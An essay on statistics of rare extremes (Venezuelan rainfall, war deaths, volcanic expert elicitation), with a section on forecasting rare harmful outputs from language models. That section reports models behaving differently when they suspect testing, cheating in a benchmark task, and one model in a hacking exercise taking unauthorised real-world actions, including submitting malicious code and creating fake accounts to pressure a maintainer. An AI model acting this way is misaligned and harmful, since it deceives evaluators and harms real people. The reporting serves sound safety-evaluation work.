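On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía airport, on the coast of Venezuela. The rains that month killed an estimated 30,000 people. The day's total was almost three times the previous daily maximum in a record that began in 1951. Such a day would come about once in 17 million years under a Gumbel curve fitted to the earlier yearly maxima.

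In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) reanalyzed the rainfall recorded before the disaster and concluded that the disaster had been far more plausible than that. In *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005) showed how much each change to the method affects the result.

| Method, using only data from before the disaster | Return period of the 1999 rainfall |
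|---|---|
| Yearly maxima, Gumbel, best-fitting curve | 17.6 million years |
| Yearly maxima, Gumbel, Bayesian predictive | 2.2 million years |
| Yearly maxima, GEV, best-fitting curve | 4,280 years |
| Yearly maxima, GEV, Bayesian predictive | 660 years |
| Daily rainfall, Bayesian, same tail all year | 260 years |
| Daily rainfall, Bayesian, two seasons | 130 years |

Estimating the curve's shape from the data made the largest difference. The Bayesian predictive version averages the exceedance probability over all plausible parameter values, instead of using only the best-fitting ones. Heavy-tailed curves give by far the highest probabilities for an event this large, so they dominate the average and shorten the return period. The last two rows use every day above a threshold, and the final one fits a separate tail for each season. A return period of 130 years means about a one-in-three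 chance of such an event in 50 years, a risk that a planner would have taken seriously.

But Coles and Pericchi chose their model after the disaster, and other defensible choices give very different answers. In *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, Süveges and Davison (2010) fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the same station's December–April rainfall, again leaving out December 1999. With a threshold that 3% of days exceeded, they estimated ξ at 0.27 and the return period at about 600 years. With a threshold that 1% of days exceeded, they estimated ξ at −0.03 and the return period at 30 million years. Both curves fitted the data acceptably. Each estimate of ξ had a standard error of 0.14, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

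Adding the disaster to the data reduced the two estimates of its return period to 65 and 300 years. Hernández, Guenni and Sansó also included it in *Extreme limit distribution of truncated models for daily rainfall*, used yearly maxima, and estimated about 500 years, with high uncertainty. So even when the data include the disaster, the estimates differ by a factor of almost eight.

### When extrapolation fails

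Süveges and Davison suspect that the Venezuelan record mixes different kinds of storm. Convection, cold fronts and air rising over mountains all produce rain, and each may have its own tail. If a common type with a light tail supplies most of the very wet days, it will determine the fitted curve, even though a rarer type with a heavy tail produces the occasional disaster. In theory, a higher threshold should bring the data closer to the generalised Pareto curve. It may have given the worse answer here because the few days above it came mostly from the common type. Van den Brink and Können's method failed for tropical winds for a similar reason.

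Gumbel warned in 1941 that extrapolation also assumes stationarity. Changing conditions can alter the apparent shape of the tail. Koutsoyiannis simulated rainfall with a light tail within each period but a scale that varied between periods. When he pooled the periods, the maxima had a heavy tail. A heavy tail in a long record may therefore reflect shifts in conditions, and a forecaster who knew the current conditions could do better than the pooled curve.

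Removing a known trend may not be enough. Süveges and Davison subtracted a ten-year moving median from summer night-time temperatures in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, from 1901 to 2006. At the threshold that standard methods recommend, the model still failed their tests for the years from about 1940 to 1965, when average temperatures had risen to a local peak.

The formulas also assume that extreme events are independent, but wet days come in groups. The Venezuelan storm brought 120, 410 and 290 mm of rain on three consecutive days. Statisticians usually treat values close together in time as one cluster and keep only the largest. This avoids counting one storm as several pieces of evidence, which would make the estimate look more certain than it is. However, the analysis then gives the return period of a 410 mm day, not of the 820 mm that the coast had to withstand over three days. The result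 can also depend on how long a gap the analyst requires between clusters.

A heavy tail can also extend too far. Sisson and colleagues' Bayesian GEV model estimates that San Juan, Puerto Rico, gets at least 1,400 mm of rain in a day once in 1,000 years, but hydrologists told them that such amounts were physically unrealistic. Sisson and colleagues tried cutting the curve off at a maximum, but they advise doing so only when the limit is definitely known, which it seldom is for rainfall.

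### Deaths in wars

No war can kill more people than are alive, so war deaths have an upper limit. Wars are also a useful test because people cause them and can change how they behave.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years with more than 3,000 deaths each. They fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the 331 with more than 25,000 deaths and estimated ξ at about 1.5. The estimate barely changed when they varied the death tolls within historians' ranges, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of trials in which they randomly deleted up to a tenth of these conflicts. With ξ above 1, the fitted mean is infinite, so the average of the record never settles, because each new largest war raises it.

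To respect the limit, Cirillo and Taleb transformed the death tolls before fitting the curve. If L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world population, a toll of y becomes

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. This leaves most wars almost unchanged but stretches tolls close to H towards infinity, so an unbounded curve can describe them. Converting back gives a finite mean. They first scaled every toll to the world population of 2015, and for conflicts above 145,000 deaths on that scale they obtained a mean of 37 million. The simple average of the recorded conflicts is 18 million. Cirillo and Taleb call the higher figure the "shadow mean" and conclude that the record seriously understates the danger.

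The higher figure depends heavily on the extrapolation. No conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the people then alive, and by their formula more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars deadlier than that. A war on that scale today would probably involve nuclear weapons, so its death toll might not follow the same distribution as those of past wars. Knowing the upper limit makes the mean finite, but it doesn't show the probability of tolls near that limit.

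*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses a narrower and better-documented dataset, which covers battle deaths in the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 deaths, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times rarer, compared with 11 to 14 times for large eruptions. Most deaths come from a few enormous wars, so small and medium-sized wars are a poor guide to the total.

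Clauset's model assumes that wars begin at a constant rate, one every 1.91 years on average, and that their sizes always come from the same distribution. It gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million. Simple counting gives almost the same figure, because one of the 95 recorded wars was that large and about 52 wars begin in a century. But the count includes only one such war in 181 years, so the 95% interval it gives for the chance per century runs from about 1% to 95%. As with super-eruptions, any narrower range depends on assuming that the largest events follow the same distribution as the smaller ones.

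### Has the rate of large wars changed?

The 43% applies to the coming century only if the rate of large wars has stayed the same. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others argue that the world has become more peaceful, citing the "long peace" since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb reply that the peace is too short to show this. In their data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths come 93 years apart on average, so a Poisson process would produce a gap of 60 years or more about half the time. They tested the conflicts since 1500 and could not reject a constant rate.

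Clauset reached a similar conclusion by simulation. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. Such wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, and 62% of them contained a 64-year period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. That is the relevant figure if people noticed the long peace only because it stood out. If they had reason in advance to expect a change after the Second World War, the relevant figure is the chance of five or fewer large wars in those particular 64 years, which is about 15% under a Poisson process with the average rate of the whole record. Neither figure is low enough to rule out chance.

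Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, ordered wars by starting date and searched for points where the distribution of battle deaths shifted, without deciding beforehand where to look. They first tested existing methods on simulated heavy-tailed data, and most of the methods detected changes that did not exist. They then combined two methods that made different errors and placed most confidence in the points that both identified. The clearest changes came around 1910 and 1950, with others around the 1830s and in 1994. This suggests that the first half of the twentieth century was unusually violent, and that the period since then seems unusually peaceful partly by comparison.

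The two results conflict less than they seem to. Fagan and colleagues looked only at the sizes of wars, not the time between them. They also included civil and colonial wars, which Clauset left out because civil wars have different causes and tend to be smaller. A change in the mix of war types could shift the combined distribution even if wars between states stayed the same.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to divide deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports little evidence of a decline in raw battle deaths, but a less warlike period after the Second World War when deaths are adjusted for population. Pinker prefers the adjusted figures because they approximate an average person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that they assume deaths rise in proportion to population, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes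 a war in Yemen deadlier. Because the world's population has grown so much, dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. The adjusted figures are useful for questions about personal risk, but estimating the chance of another war with 16 million battle deaths requires the raw figures.

The death tolls are also uncertain. Historians commonly put the deaths in China's nineteenth-century Taiping rebellion at about 20 million, and some estimates reach 70 million. Clauset and Fagan and colleagues both used a dataset that records about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion's second phase and none for the first, where the number is unknown. Researchers must also decide whether the two world wars were separate events or one conflict with a pause, which changes both the number of very large wars and the gaps between them.

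Five large wars where the long-run average predicts eight or nine is some evidence, though weak, of a lower rate, so Cirillo goes too far in the survey *Forecasting* (2020) when he says that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". In their article, he and Taleb inconsistently describe the data as neither for nor against a structural change, but end by calling humanity "as violent as usual" over the past 500 years. Failing to detect a change is not evidence that none occurred, especially with so few large wars. Clauset accepts that the rate may have fallen and argues only that the fall cannot have been dramatic. By his calculation, the slower post-war rate of large wars would have to continue until about 2100 before the difference became statistically significant. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner.

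## Sampling AI models to estimate how often rare outputs occur

Developers can sample a language model's outputs as often as their budget allows, which isn't possible with events such as large wars. Harmful outputs are therefore the one part of AI risk for which developers can produce a large record on demand. Even so, safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If 10,000 queries produce no harmful output, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 300,000 harmful outputs per billion queries.

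### From a small test to a large deployment

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and usually picks one at random. The same query can therefore produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces a given harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries that have each produced only refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a trillion, and sampling each once is unlikely to reveal the difference.

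If the harmful output is a fixed sentence, researchers can calculate its probability without sampling. They multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. This takes a single pass through the model and works even for very small probabilities.

The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, just as a longer rainfall record tends to contain a wetter wettest day. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the level that only one query in n reaches, so Q(1,000) is roughly what to expect from the worst of 1,000 queries. They found that for large n it approximately follows

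−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−d)

where A and d are constants. With logarithmic scales on both axes, a plot of −ln Q(n) against n is then a straight line. The forecaster calculates elicitation probabilities for the test queries, fits the line to the ten highest, and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in queries then cuts −ln Q(n) by a third, which gives the remaining rows of this table.

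| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The straight line follows from extreme value theory when the shape parameter ξ is set to zero on the transformed scale. Hydrologists long set ξ to zero for rainfall too. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by analogy with the training of language models, where a similar measure of error falls along a straight line as computation increases. They suggest that searching for the worst of n queries resembles taking n steps of optimisation. They leave testing other values of ξ to future work.

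### How well the forecasts did

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics and used an AI model to write 100,000 queries about each. They measured how likely four Anthropic models were to respond to each query with a particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

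The riskiest query matters less when the small risks from many other queries add up. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful output have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment, and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold. They based the threshold forecasts on the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, using samples in which no query had exceeded the threshold.

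Another test concerned misaligned actions. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as health assistant. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers forecast the share of prompts that would lead it to choose the misaligned answer, using samples in which none had.

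For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries, not just the ten highest. They measured average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into factors.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
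| Share of queries above a threshold | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 12,500 |

The straight line did far better, because typical queries are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones, but its errors were still large. Only 72% of its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the typical error of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the errors were on the cautious side, with only 34% of the forecasts too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

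The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5. When a deployment query produced the harmful answer more than half the time but no test query had, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases. However, this experiment covered much higher probabilities than the main test, because a few hundred samples cannot measure a chance of one in a million.

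The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. That doubles the length of the extrapolated line on the log-log plot, though Jones and colleagues describe it as only slightly more extrapolation. It also assumes that no rare kind of query, absent from the test, produces the most extreme values, as tropical cyclones do in wind records.

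### The risk of a single query

Better forecasts require better estimates for each query, made without sampling it thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no special wording to get around the safeguards, and had another model judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

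To estimate such small probabilities cheaply, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern in its internal activity that leads to refusals. They sample k answers from this version and correct for how much likelier it was to give them:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if the judge rates answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. If half the samples are harmful and each harmful one is 5,000 times more likely under the unsafe version than under the original, the estimated risk is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

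The unsafe version must give harmful answers often, but in the same ways as the original. If it rarely gives the harmful answers that the original would, most estimates come out too low. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the opening words, and choose the combination that should give the most stable estimates. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for similar accuracy.

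Researchers checked the estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query and left out queries whose samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison therefore gives little support to estimates far below one in 10,000, such as the method's estimate of five in a trillion for one query to the model Phi-4.

Small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, without asking it to defeat any safeguards. When Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, its estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for one of the paraphrases.

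Grok-3 refused to rewrite four of the requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The formula's predictions closely matched the deployment set at several values of τ.

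That test is much easier than predicting a real deployment. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, and because the split was random, almost every request had paraphrases in both. The queries in the deployment set were therefore mostly new wordings of familiar requests. Assigning all 25 paraphrases of a request to the same set would have shown whether the estimates carry over to new subjects. The formula also uses the evaluation results directly, without fitting a tail, so it assigns zero probability to any risk higher than the highest in the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues, which would remove that limit but bring back the assumption of a straight line.

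### Different queries in deployment

Both methods assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is a form of stationarity. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ. They hope that past queries will be representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest using earlier traffic or a small trial release as the test set. But they acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that users find new uses as models improve. If a paraphrase can raise the risk from one in a million to 19%, a modest change in how people phrase their requests could matter more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests.

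Jones and colleagues also propose repeating the forecast during deployment, using current queries. This would catch gradual changes, but an attacker who finds a new technique may succeed before the forecast reflects it.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that examines models before release, reports that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

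A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behavior. But in an extreme case, a model might suspect a test in 96% of tests and never in ordinary use, and never misbehave when it suspects one. The measured rate of harmful outputs would then be one twenty-fifth of the rate in ordinary use. If 10,000 test queries produced no harmful outputs, the correct upper bound for ordinary use would be 7.5 million harmful outputs in a billion, not 300,000. More test queries would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

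Some evidence suggests that a model's belief that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when an added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold, a correction worked out for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

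Tests can also overstate how often a model fails in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. A forecaster therefore can't simply multiply test results by a safety factor. Hsu and Arnesen are starting to track the gap between test and real-use behavior directly, which requires data from both.

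A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise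 evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

### Why a rate of harmful outputs is not a rate of catastrophes

Even if a developer knew exactly how often a model would produce harmful outputs in ordinary use, the chance of a catastrophe would still depend on what happened after each output, including whether anyone acted on it and whether other safeguards stopped them. In AISI's exercise, for example, the model took unauthorised actions in 21% of runs, but AISI (2026) reports that the incident, though serious, caused no real-world harm.

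The outputs in these experiments also vary greatly in how much they could contribute to a disaster. One of Jones and colleagues' target sentences names two household products that produce chlorine gas when mixed, and one of Angell and colleagues' requests is for help with fake reviews of a rival bar. A rate per query gives equal weight to queries from a curious student and a capable terrorist, although almost all of the danger may come from the terrorist.

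Volcanologists can extend their curve from frequent small eruptions to rare large ones because magnitude measures the size of the event. In Jones and colleagues' forecasts, the horizontal axis is the number of queries and the vertical axis is based on the probability of a fixed behaviour. Extending the line to a billion queries predicts how likely the worst of them is to produce the same harmful sentence. The line cannot be used to predict outputs that would do a thousand times more damage, because neither axis measures damage.

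A catastrophe might also come from a long series of actions, none of which a judge would classify as harmful on its own. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason step by step before answering. They show how to extend their formula to conversations, but this requires a second model to simulate the user. They also note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge fails to detect.

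Failures of AI systems can share a cause, but calculating a simple rate assumes they are independent. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. All four happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected models to the open internet. Dividing four by 9.2 million would give a precise-looking rate, but the number of future incidents depends mostly on whether someone makes a similar error again.

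## Structured expert elicitation in volcanology

When a volcano becomes restless, officials may have only days to decide whether to evacuate. Its past eruptions are usually too few to show how likely it is to explode next month, so officials ask volcanologists for their judgement, and volcanologists often disagree. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements.

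The best-known elicitation procedure that scores experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed in the 1980s for the European Space Agency. The experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well on these then get more weight on the questions of interest.

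### The Guadeloupe evacuation of 1976

In 1902 an eruption of Montagne Pelée killed as many as 29,000 people on the French Caribbean island of Martinique. When a volcano on Guadeloupe, another French island, showed unrest in 1976, the authorities put avoiding deaths above almost everything else and evacuated a large area for several months, but the feared eruption never came. Scientists had quarrelled in public with each other, with journalists and with politicians, and critics later attacked their advice from all sides. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes bitter recriminations and a loss of credibility for the whole science.

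In 1994, with Guadeloupe in mind, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo suggested that volcanologists use the classical model in the next crisis. That crisis began in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after 400 years of quiet. The volcano takes up a third of the island, so the whole population had reason to worry. The scientists monitoring it had different specialisms, joined and left over the months, and disagreed widely about what would happen. They were the first to use a formal elicitation procedure during a volcanic emergency.

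### Statistical accuracy

In the classical model, an expert answers each question with three values. The expert assigns a 5% chance to the true value being below the lowest, a 50% chance to it being below the middle one, and a 95% chance to it being below the highest. The lowest and highest values therefore enclose a 90% interval.

Experts answer seed questions and target questions in the same format. Ideally, a seed question concerns the same subject as the targets and has an answer that nobody knows yet. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of asking experts in November about vaccination rates that an official report will publish in December. Such questions are hard to find, so most studies use past data that the experts are unlikely to have seen.

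The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the four intervals in those proportions. If N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ the share of true values that fell into interval i, and pᵢ the share expected, the mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The statistical accuracy score, often called the calibration score, is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were exactly right would show a mismatch of at least D by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which D approximately follows when there are many questions. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means an expert with accurate probabilities would rarely show a mismatch this large.

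Suppose two experts answer the same ten seed questions.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | D | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For expert A, D is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.5 ln 1.11), or about 1.5. Nine of the ten true values fell inside A's 90% intervals, but only four fell inside B's. B is overconfident. (Hanea and Nane use B's pattern as an example of poor calibration and put the score at around one in a hundred, but their own formula gives 0.0018.)

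B's pattern is common among real experts. Hanea and Nane plotted the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% were below 0.05, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis.

### Informativeness and weights

An expert could avoid B's mistake by giving enormously wide intervals. Someone whose intervals captured all ten true values, five on each side of the median, would still score 0.55 for accuracy. The classical model therefore has a second score, informativeness, which measures how narrowly the expert has concentrated the probability. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's values and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the fraction of this range that interval i occupies, the score for the question is

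I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the questions. When the answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the range on a logarithmic scale. For a percentage, where the range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The score does not depend on the true value being anywhere near the expert's interval.

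The weight is the product of the two scores, subject to a cutoff α:

w = C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

where C is statistical accuracy. If A's average informativeness is 0.55 and B's is 1.15, their weights before any cutoff are about 0.38 and 0.002. A gets 99.5% of the total, although B's answers were twice as informative. Accuracy nearly always dominates in this way. With ten experts and twenty seed questions, Aspinall writes, accuracy scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while informativeness seldom differs by more than a factor of three.

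The cutoff is meant to encourage honest answers. Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that, with a cutoff, an expert who answers many questions can expect the highest weight only by stating what he or she really believes. The theory requires a cutoff but does not fix its value, so analysts usually try several. They score each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cutoff that gives the best score. This often leaves most of the panel with no weight.

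The analyst combines the answers by taking a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Averaging their 5% and 95% values would be simpler but can give absurd results. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gives the example of one expert with a 90% interval from 0 to 1 and another with an interval from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts considered very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities preserves the disagreement, because the resulting distribution is spread between 0 and 11.

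### What the Montserrat scientists forecast

The organisers on Montserrat wrote their seed questions in a hurry during the first weeks of the crisis. They wanted to test how people reasoned about volcanic hazards, not how much they had read. For example, participants had to estimate the published cost of a well-known evacuation and the percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, the fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that were the main danger on the island. More than 70 scientists and technicians took the test over the following decade.

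The target questions followed an event tree, a branching diagram of what the volcano might do, with a probability on each branch. An early version covered the next six months. The first branch was whether magma was causing the unrest. Later branches covered whether a lava dome or an explosion would come first, whether the dome would keep growing, and whether pyroclastic flows would stay in one valley or reach areas to the north and west. The team estimated the probabilities for this tree three times between August 1995 and August 1996.

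The scientists put the elicited ranges into a computer simulation that drew random values thousands of times and counted the casualties in each run. Officials received the results as curves showing the probability of at least a given number of deaths. The curves for September 2001 showed how much the risk would fall if the authorities moved the exclusion zone boundary further from the volcano, with the risks from hurricanes and earthquakes included for comparison.

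The public saw a simplified event tree without the uncertainty ranges, because Aspinall and his colleagues thought the ranges would make it too hard to understand. Those ranges could be very wide. In a typical question from *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), experts estimated the probability that the next significant development within a year would be a return of flowing lava. Their combined answer was 34%, with an interval from 6% to 66%.

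According to Aspinall, the main benefit was to how the team worked. Members answered semi-confidentially and their answers were weighted by their scores, so the team took account of local technicians and junior scientists whose views a traditional hierarchy would have ignored. Nobody had to defend a life-or-death forecast alone in front of politicians. However, many volcanologists were unfamiliar with probability as a degree of belief, and the procedure needed a trained facilitator, who is hard to find in an emergency.

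### How the forecasts turned out

Because the eruption lasted so long, many of the target questions eventually got answers. Aspinall scored 110 of the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier skill score compares this with a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts)/(Brier score of the reference)

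A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does no better than the reference has a skill of 0. Of the 110 forecasts, 84 (76%) had positive skill. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 61 had positive skill, or 81% (Aspinall's slide prints 83%). The other 14 included some important scenarios, and Aspinall attributes their lack of positive skill to caution.

This is evidence that the panel could forecast, which few methods for rare hazards can offer, but it is weaker than it looks. Weather forecasters use the long-run climate as their reference, but Aspinall does not say what reference was used for Montserrat. If it was a 50% chance for every yes-or-no event, any forecast on the right side of 50% would count as a success. Counting positive scores also gives a barely useful forecast the same weight as an excellent one. And Aspinall was evaluating his own work, since he had helped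 to introduce and run the procedure. His 2014 review of the Montserrat assessments, written with Geoff Wadge, is now the standard citation for the claim that elicitation can help to predict volcanic hazards.

The failures on life-threatening scenarios also show that forecasting skill and usefulness can differ. Overstating a danger lowers the score, but officials may prefer it to understating one. Too much caution can also do harm, as the evacuation in Guadeloupe had shown.

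### Practice since Montserrat

Experts no longer need to gather in one place for an elicitation. In April 2021, 28 people in nine countries joined a video call to rehearse a crisis at Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of La Réunion. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (Tadini, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. In the scenario, a vent opened just uphill from a town of about 6,000 people. The local observatory had almost no experience with such an event, because since it opened in 1979 the volcano had erupted 81 times inside its uninhabited caldera and only twice outside it.

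The participants had 45 minutes to answer 16 seed questions, most of them about the island's terrain, population and past eruptions. They then received four invented bulletins, 20 minutes apart, each with three target questions, such as the chance of an eruption within six hours or the time at which lava would cut the town in two. The analysts processed the answers over the next 18 hours. They concluded that such an eruption would probably differ greatly from those of recent decades, and that evacuation plans should include an elicitation prepared in advance. The exercise could not test the forecasts, because the eruption was imaginary, but it showed that a scattered group can complete the procedure as quickly as a crisis would require.

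It also showed how easily a question can be misunderstood. Before the elicitation, the organisers asked how certain the participants would need to be before telling officials that no eruption would happen by the next day. Most wanted at least 80% certainty. The organisers dropped a companion question about answering "yes" because it was so ambiguous that about half the group interpreted it inconsistently.

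Software has removed much of the clerical work, such as copying dozens of questionnaires by hand. In *Software-driven structured expert judgment*, Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of ELICIPY, a program that manages the questionnaires, calculates the weights and now also measures how far the experts agree. They demonstrated it on Kolumbo, an active submarine volcano in the Aegean Sea, with 20 seed questions and 64 target questions. Analysts still have to find good seed questions themselves, which is slow.

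### Testing performance weights against equal weights

Weighting experts equally avoids the need to score them, which takes work and which some of them dislike. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, compared equal weights with performance weights on 45 panels, covering subjects from volcanoes and dams to nuclear accidents and share prices. They ranked each combination by the product of its accuracy and informativeness on the seed questions. Performance weights beat both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 panels. In another 15, performance weighting gave all the weight to the best expert, so those two tied. The best expert won outright in two panels and equal weights in one.

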